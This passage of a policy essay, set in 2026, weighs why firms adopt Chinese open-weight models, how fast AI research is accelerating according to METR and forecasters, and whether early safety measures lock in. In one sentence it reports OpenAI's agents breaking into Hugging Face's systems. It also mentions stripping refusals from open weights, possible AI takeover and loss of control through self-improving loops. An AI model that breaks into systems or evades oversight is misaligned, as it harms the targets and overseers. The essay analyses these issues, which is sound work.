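Trust mattered here too, though not in the way Lehane describes. Limits that might reassure a civilian made this customer see the supplier as a risk, and the appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. Anthropic's other business does not seem to have suffered. In *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, Nolan (2026) reports that 43.5% of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp were paying Anthropic in July, and that this share had risen more over the month than any rival's. The figures can't show whether Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon attracted any of these customers.

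### Why American firms choose Chinese models

If guardrails push many users away, some of the clearest evidence should come from firms that switch to open-weight models, because anyone can remove those models' guardrails. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on US companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It says companies are turning to these models because they are cheap, can be customised and perform nearly as well as the best American ones, and it does not list freedom from guardrails as a reason.

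An explanation based on price suits the chairmen's plan for the United States to build cheap open-weight models of its own and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work. Firms under investigation by Congress also had a motive to cite price, since few would volunteer that they had picked a Chinese model because it refuses fewer requests. But Airbnb's chief executive gave his reason in October 2025, six months before the investigation began. A letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quotes him as saying the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

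How the firms use the models also suggests that they chose them for their price. Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A guest who wants to change a booking is unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so Airbnb would gain almost nothing from looser guardrails.

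Fortune (2026) reported that in July a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If each of Airbnb's daily exchanges took 1,000 tokens of output, they would cost $4,000 a day at the first price and about $70 at the second. Changing a booking doesn't require Fable 5, so a sensible buyer would also look at cheaper American models. But guardrails can explain very little of this price gap. Anthropic says its newer classifiers use about 1% as much computing as the model itself, so if prices followed computing use, removing the classifiers would save a customer about 50 cents of the $50.

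Similarly, Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Chinese models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using the best models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Lehane agrees that most open models compete on cost, control and latency (how quickly they answer), although that view is convenient for a company that sells the more capable closed models.

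Customisation is a separate reason. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Qwen, and that the legal technology firm Harvey trained a version of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it says beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. A firm with the weights can train a model on its own documents as much as it likes. It can also train away refusals, so a firm that cites customisation could also be motivated by a dislike of guardrails, but neither company gave that as its reason.

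The shift was still small in the summer. Among the AI-buying businesses that Ramp tracks, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found no drop in spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, which Kharazian takes as a sign that they won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Guardrails may also have limited Fable's use, since it had Anthropic's strictest ones and its classifier had just become stricter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much and made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens, but it also had guardrails on security work. Because the two models differed in both price and guardrails, the sales figures can't separate the effects of each.

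Security work is the main exception. Hugging Face switched models because it was refused help, not because of price. A security team that switches for this reason now gives up less capability than it once did. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Soni and Singh that US guardrails on cybersecurity were creating an opening for competitors. He recommended giving different users different levels of access rather than removing the guardrails.

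The spread of Chinese models also counts against the trust claim. In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China warned that Chinese state-backed models covertly censor and manipulate information, a warning the House Homeland Security Committee cited in its letter to Airbnb. Six months after the report, Airbnb was still relying on Qwen. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, that companies will always ignore security and safety to lower their initial costs. That is too strong, since Airbnb runs its models on computers in the United States, which gives it some control over its customers' data. But this protects firms against the developer and doesn't require guardrails on what the model will answer.

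The price advantage may not last. The chairmen report that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If those models become more expensive and American firms keep using them, price was not the firms' only reason for using them. Researchers could then ask those firms whether they stayed for the customisation or for the lack of refusals.

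## Why the next few years might be decisive, and how fast AI is moving

Some people call the next few years decisive, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Their claim assumes that societies cannot change their safety measures as easily as a firm can switch models when prices or guardrails change.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

One way the next few years might be decisive is if most of the danger falls in them. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year for the next five years, then 0.1% a year for the following 50 because defences have caught up. The risk is then about 10% over the first five years and 5% over the next 50. But safety work done in the first five years will still achieve little if nobody knows how to lower the 2%.

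"Decisive" can also mean that safety work has more effect now than it will later, which can be true even if the danger is far off. Dempsey argues in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that safety advocates have about a year before they lose their influence over developers to stock market listings and competition. That influence depends on skilled researchers being scarce, and AI may soon do much of those researchers' work. Dempsey, who is not a safety researcher, also summarises a technical argument by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that today's models are aligned (they do what their developers intend) partly because people can still check their work directly. Hubinger wants to use trustworthy models for alignment research before the harder problems arrive.

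People may also mean that nobody will be able to undo the choices made now. A developer cannot recall open weights, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. A legislature could adopt a clumsy form for reporting AI incidents and keep it for decades. This would create a lot of paperwork but no catastrophe.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the decisive period to come later, between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at planning and research. He argues that until then, politicians will not accept measures on the necessary scale or know enough about the technology to design them. He still wants people to start work now on job losses, unequal access to AI and governments' technical knowledge, so that politics is calm enough for good decisions when that period comes. He concedes that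 his argument does not apply if superintelligence follows human-level AI almost at once.

These differences affect what people should do. Someone who expects danger soon has reason to restrict the riskiest uses now, while someone who thinks safety work is unusually effective now should fund more of it. Fear of an irreversible mistake can even be a reason to delay a decision.

### The argument in premises

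The usual argument for urgency has three premises:

1. Very capable AI will arrive soon.
2. Safety measures that people adopt before then will persist afterwards.
3. People already know enough to choose those measures well.

If all three premises are true, people should put good safety measures in place within the next few years, because the same effort will achieve less later. But if AI arrives slowly, there will be time to correct early mistakes. If early measures do not persist, whoever is in charge when very capable AI arrives will choose again. And if people know too little, they may entrench bad measures. Someone who thinks the premises are independent and gives them probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50% should put only 24% on all three being true. That could still justify acting if the measures are cheap and the stakes are high.

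Writing for OpenAI in September 2026, Lehane argued that policymakers have "a closing window to establish durable safeguards", which he compared to the defender's window in cybersecurity. His evidence that AI is advancing quickly included OpenAI's finding that AI agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He also expected models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer to today's best.

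Lehane hoped that states would converge on common safeguards, which would become a national baseline in practice and could later be written into federal law by Congress. He thought enough was known to require common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity. He admitted that no first step would be perfect, but he considered waiting too long the greater risk and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

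The comparison is loose because AISI's measurements of the open-weight lag give a rough length for the defender's window, but nobody has a similar measure for the policy window. Lehane names no event after which a law would come too late. He also asks for a durable framework and for rules that change with the technology. Both are possible if institutions such as independent assessors last while the technical requirements change, but then the requirements are not locked in.

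OpenAI's behaviour suggests that early positions can change quickly. It now supports some California bills it had declined to endorse, which Lehane attributes to the recent jump in capabilities. He also promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough. If developers can do that, they partly choose when very capable AI arrives.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

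The most direct evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

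The main measurement in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the result to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

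*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) bases its case for faster progress partly on models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration for themselves. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that the pace otherwise did not change.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but it calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which is a reason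 to trust its good faith. But it also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI is doubling the pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted material.

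Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To get four units instead of two with no extra growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple. That progress in turn requires researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour:

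algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour)

Tripling it therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The tenfold estimate is sensitive to how strongly algorithmic progress depends on labour. If progress rose with labour to the power of two thirds instead of one half, tripling progress would take only about five times the labour. The staff's figure is not strong confirmation, since people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

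AI can be improving fast while the catastrophic risks from current models are still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for when AI doubles progress, which Cotra judged the company had passed. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

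### Forecasts that became shorter

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the group member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

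They used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Estimated arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff at AI companies report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
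| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so an error in either would shift several dates. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

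The full model had forecast badly. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration METR measured, AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Even with the settings of the group's fastest forecaster, the model had put the chance of a multiple that high by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the runs consistent with the new estimate, which is a reasonable way to update the model but does not test it. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure from all developers' models, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.3. That would have been only slightly surprising, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

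*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The new date is a judgement about the future, not a direct measurement. If Sentinel's forecasters were also reacting to METR, their revision adds little independent evidence. The same is true of some of the individual views in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

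The best evidence against the short-timeline forecasts comes from how AI performs inside the companies that build it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected and actual task lengths, measured by how long the work would take a person. At an 80% success rate, a projection from benchmark scores gives tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models can complete in the company's own research, and 41 times as long for Google's models. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too high for both companies. The gap has been growing, because the length of tasks OpenAI's models can handle internally rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

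Naam's figures are compatible with METR's, since models can improve twice as fast and still fail at long, messy jobs. But Naam's figures make it risky to assume that a doubled pace of progress on benchmarks will soon let AI replace a research team. Better measurements may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

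### Why normal technology would take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which its use spreads and organisations and laws adapt. Methods can improve suddenly while the later stages remain slow.

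Their main precedent is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more autonomy. In August 2024, generative AI had a similar gap between use and effect, with 40% of US adults using it but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involving it.

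Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some learning cannot be rushed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people. Much of what organisations know is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

This argument is meant to hold however fast AI methods improve, because Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's assessment and still expect hospitals, courts and factories to change slowly. This makes the first premise ambiguous, because very capable AI could exist in 2027 and take until 2050 to spread through the economy.

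The date that matters depends on the danger. AI can displace most office workers only after most offices use it, but one attacker with a capable model can break into a power company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems before any slow industry could adopt them. So people who fear that developers will lose control of a model before releasing it have reason to reject the view that risk comes mostly from deployment. AI research may also be the sector where AI spreads fastest, because the companies that invent the methods are the first to use them.

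*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, Narayanan denied that handing tasks to AI amounts to automating the research process, or that automation guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion.

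Narayanan cited programming as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects the same in research, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that scientists can become more productive while science slows down, for instance if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

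METR's assessment came out a few weeks later and is the most relevant reply, although METR did not write it as one. It suggests that automation at Anthropic has led to faster progress, at least on benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that benchmarks overstate real-world value because the easiest tasks to score are the least like professional work, and Naam's data support this. If doubled progress on benchmarks starts to let models finish much longer jobs inside AI companies, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about research will look much weaker, but their argument about hospitals will be largely unaffected.

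Narayanan still thinks people could lose control if AI systems improved their successors in a closed loop without human involvement, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Lehane, who believes that time is short, also opposes such a loop until developers can run it safely. Both accept that it is not happening now.

### Earlier claims that time was short

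In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading developer agreed to the pause. Companies have since released many stronger models without a civilisational catastrophe.

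The letter's signatories did not predict a catastrophe by any particular date, so the absence of one so far does not make the letter a false alarm. That absence is strong evidence against people who thought disaster almost certain, but only weak evidence against those who thought it possible. Someone who gave a catastrophe a 10% chance each year would have expected to get through three years without one 73% of the time, compared with 12.5% for someone who gave it a 50% chance each year.

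Missing the pause proposed in the 2023 letter did not end the chance to regulate AI or build safeguards. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both on the safety of the most advanced models, have since become law, and Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers after 2023. But missing the pause may have ended the chance of an easy one, since fewer companies could build leading models in 2023 and China's open-weight models were further behind.

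Most forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

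The AI Futures Project also overestimated the pace of progress at first. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The project's forecasts have also shifted. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one member's estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but conceded "huge weaknesses" in their original method. Three months later they shortened their forecasts again, this time by a lot.

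The group's forecast changed this much in one autumn, so it could change back. But even if the latest forecast is as over-optimistic as those of the company heads, and what the group expects in about a year takes between one and three, AI able to replace the best human researchers would still arrive within the next few years, between late 2027 and late 2029.

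## Whether early safety measures last

If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives between late 2027 and late 2029, a safety measure that starts today needs to last only one to three years to still be in force then. The argument for urgency also depends on early measures staying in place afterwards because they have become too difficult to change. Economists have studied how this can happen with technologies, and AI policy now has a short record of its own.

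### How a poor choice can become permanent

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on what happened earlier and not only on present conditions. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars have just arrived and no rule says which side of the road to use. Each driver is safer on the side that most others use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone ends up on it, and no driver can gain by switching alone, even if the other side would have been better.

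The cause is increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argued that increasing returns can lock an economy into the worse of two technologies. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces Arthur's example, in which each new adopter's payoff depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology.

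| Previous adopters of the same technology | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter can get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. The next can get slightly more than 10 from A and still only 4 from B, so they also choose A, as does everyone after them. Yet B is better once more than 30 people have adopted it. If 100 people adopt A one after another, their payoffs add up to 1,495, but the total would have been 1,885 if they had all adopted B.

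Suppose a government wants to move people to B by paying each new adopter the difference until B can compete without help. If it starts at once, it pays 20 adopters a total of 63. If it waits until 50 people have adopted A, it pays 37 adopters a total of about 207, more than three times as much to correct the same mistake.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that typewriter keyboards followed this pattern. Christopher Sholes, who invented the layout, had rearranged the keys to stop the metal arms that printed the letters from jamming. Other manufacturers soon found ways to avoid jams altogether, and some used a more sensible layout. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. But when touch typing arrived late in the decade, its teachers used QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the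 layout, and students learned the layout because offices had the machines. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines started to offer QWERTY too.

David identified three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of a system must fit together, as typists' training had to fit the keyboard. The system must become cheaper for each user as it grows. And people must have invested in something hard to convert. Typists had to retrain to use a different layout, even though a factory could change its keys cheaply.

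A classifier setting barely meets these conditions, because a developer can change it without requiring changes from anyone outside the company. A reporting format that several states have written into law meets them much better. Companies, auditors and regulators all have to use it, each additional state that adopts it saves companies from preparing a different report, and staff spend time learning it.

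### Why bad standards may not survive

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, object that the people in Arthur's example do nothing to avoid an obvious loss. A company that owns technology B can sell it below cost to the first adopters and charge later ones more. In the example, spending 63 on discounts would create 390 in additional value. Buyers who expect many others to follow can also see that B will be better. A large employer could switch by itself, as firms with many typists would have done if another keyboard had been much faster.

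They also dispute the history. August Dvorak himself supervised the often-cited US Navy study that found his keyboard far superior. Sony's Beta video format had a two-year head start but still lost to VHS, because buyers quickly switched to the format that could record for longer.

An earlier paper by Liebowitz and Margolis, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated lasting mistakes that nobody could have foreseen from those that people could have avoided with what they knew. Only the avoidable kind shows that a market has failed, and they think it is rare. Puffert replies that foresight is often poor when a technology is new, which is when people choose. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught the typists.

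A legislature that writes rules for models nobody has built yet must choose when it knows least, a difficulty called the Collingridge dilemma. An honest mistake can be as hard for it to live with as an avoidable one.

The objection is also weaker in politics. As Pierson (2000) points out, nobody can patent a better institution and profit from its adoption. Politicians have shorter time horizons than investors, competition between institutions is weak, and most political systems are designed to make change difficult. Liebowitz and Margolis partly agree, writing that they are "less sanguine" about avoiding lock-in where new law grows out of old law.

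They do cite one encouraging study, in which Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein examined how American states adopted statutes for limited liability companies. The states' laws tended to converge, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. If AI law works the same way, other states may settle on common rules that differ from California's.

### Which measures can be undone

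Safety measures differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Measure | Who can reverse it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier setting | The developer | Days or weeks of retraining and testing |
| Company policy | The company's leadership | A new version of the policy |
| Executive order | The president | A signature |
| Statute | The legislature, or a court | Votes in each chamber and usually an executive's consent, or a successful lawsuit |
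| Institution | Whoever funds it or gives it authority | A political fight to close it, and years to rebuild it |
| Release of model weights | Nobody | Impossible once others have copies |

Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers within weeks of its launch. The company can change its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, almost as easily. It lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025.

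The order of the table is approximate, because a popular executive order can outlast an unpopular statute, and a government can defund an institution without closing it. Leicht writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, made an unlikely return from "what seemed like a deathbed". He thinks it came back because it was good at its work.

Model weights differ from everything else in the table because publishing them is permanent, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. Those who want stronger safeguards first can cite this as a reason to wait. Those who want wider use first may see the permanence as the main reason to publish, since publication is the only way to guarantee access that no later government or company can withdraw.

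### Promises and deadlines that moved

Three well-known early measures did not last in their original form. One was the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that the framework would have imposed the first export controls on model weights and a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The framework was easier to rescind because companies had not yet had to organise their business around it.

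Anthropic's pause commitment lasted longer, from September 2023 to February 2026. The company had defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. When it dropped the commitment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

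The commitment had been weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote in the old policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. It kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including the classifiers, and gave up promises about safeguards it had not yet built.

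That difference fits David's account. Anthropic had spent years building its classifiers, and keeping them cost relatively little. A promise to stop work in the future would have become harder to keep as competition increased, and nothing outside the company depended on it. In November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Under the old policy, reaching a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to adopt much stronger safeguards, pause or use the escape clause. Version 3.0 of the new policy instead committed the company to pursuing the relevant goals on a public roadmap, which it describes as non-binding.

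The EU has kept the structure of its AI Act but delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as some of those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to systems built into products, such as some medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, a delay of one year.

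Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the omnibus the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act since the EU adopted it in June 2024. Besides loosening the law, the amendments added new prohibitions, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, says the act keeps its basic approach of regulating systems by risk.

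Some critics object to keeping that approach. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and buy time. If Raposo is right, the EU has kept the part of the law that most needed changing. Supporters can answer that companies and regulators needed more time to prepare. A developer in 2024 could have predicted the categories of the 2026 law much better than its dates.

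### The rules now taking shape

The pause commitment in Anthropic's policy is gone, but the policy became a model for others. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then drew on the same idea. The law now requires large developers to write and publish such frameworks.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new leading model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone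 is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not specify which guardrails a model must have. A company may weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even this requirement might not have applied when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, because the commitment was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary and keeps separate from its framework for complying with SB 53.

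New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office may matter more than the reporting deadline, since its staff will gain expertise and have reasons to defend the law. Congress could still override both states' laws, though Lehane wants it to build on them instead.

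The federal executive order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity sets up a nominally voluntary process in which the government can examine powerful models before their release. Leicht reports that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, will decide which models the process covers, and that the government will have four weeks to consider each one. David Sacks, who opposed the original version, got that period shortened. A later president could revoke the order in a day, though developers might by then have built their release schedules around the review.

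The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline for minimum standards on internal controls is 31 January 2027.

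These standards may be the current measures most likely to become locked in, even though they have no legal force. Auditors' methods have to fit the records that companies keep. Auditing six companies to one standard is cheaper than using six standards, and both auditors and companies will train people to apply it. A weak checklist could then survive because everyone knows how to complete it. But an auditor can learn a new checklist faster than a typist can learn a new keyboard, so regular revisions would avoid much of the problem.

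An international agreement would be harder to reach and harder to undo. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) that Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by late 2027. That timing fits the shorter forecasts of AI progress. But governments that hurry to agree may accept vague terms and would then need each other's consent to make those terms more precise.

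### Section 230 as a precedent

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shows that an early technology rule can last. Congress passed it in 1996, when few people used the internet. It generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A person defamed by a forum post can usually sue the person who wrote it but not the forum. The law also protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith.

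A federal appeals court interpreted this protection broadly in 1997, and other courts followed. Companies then built search engines, review sites and social networks that would have been much riskier to run without it. By the 2020s, politicians in both parties wanted to change the law, but many Republicans thought platforms removed too much content and many Democrats thought they removed too little. In nearly 30 years, Congress significantly narrowed the protection only once, with a 2018 exception concerning sex trafficking and prostitution.

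All the conditions for lock-in are present, including heavy investment that depends on the rule and opponents who cannot agree on a replacement. But the rule may also have survived partly on its merits, since its defenders credit it with making the modern internet possible.

Another part of the act that contains Section 230 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck that part down in June 1997, 16 months after it became law, for violating free speech. Anyone who cites Section 230 as proof that early rules last is overlooking the part that was struck down.

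Section 230 is also an imperfect guide to safety rules because it relieves companies of a burden, and the rich, well-organised companies that benefit have defended it for decades. A duty to test models or report incidents costs companies money, while its benefits are spread across the public. That kind of rule needs other defenders, such as auditors and oversight offices. Once their jobs depend on the rule, they have a reason to protect it, even if it stops being useful.

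### Whether security controls only tighten

Leicht argues that controls imposed in the name of security will accumulate. He expects the government to respond to each danger, such as jailbreaks, theft of model weights or the copying of models by rivals, with its own restriction. Officials will go too far at first, and critics will get only part of each restriction removed. Eventually, he predicts, companies will need permission to host a model, release it or send its weights abroad.

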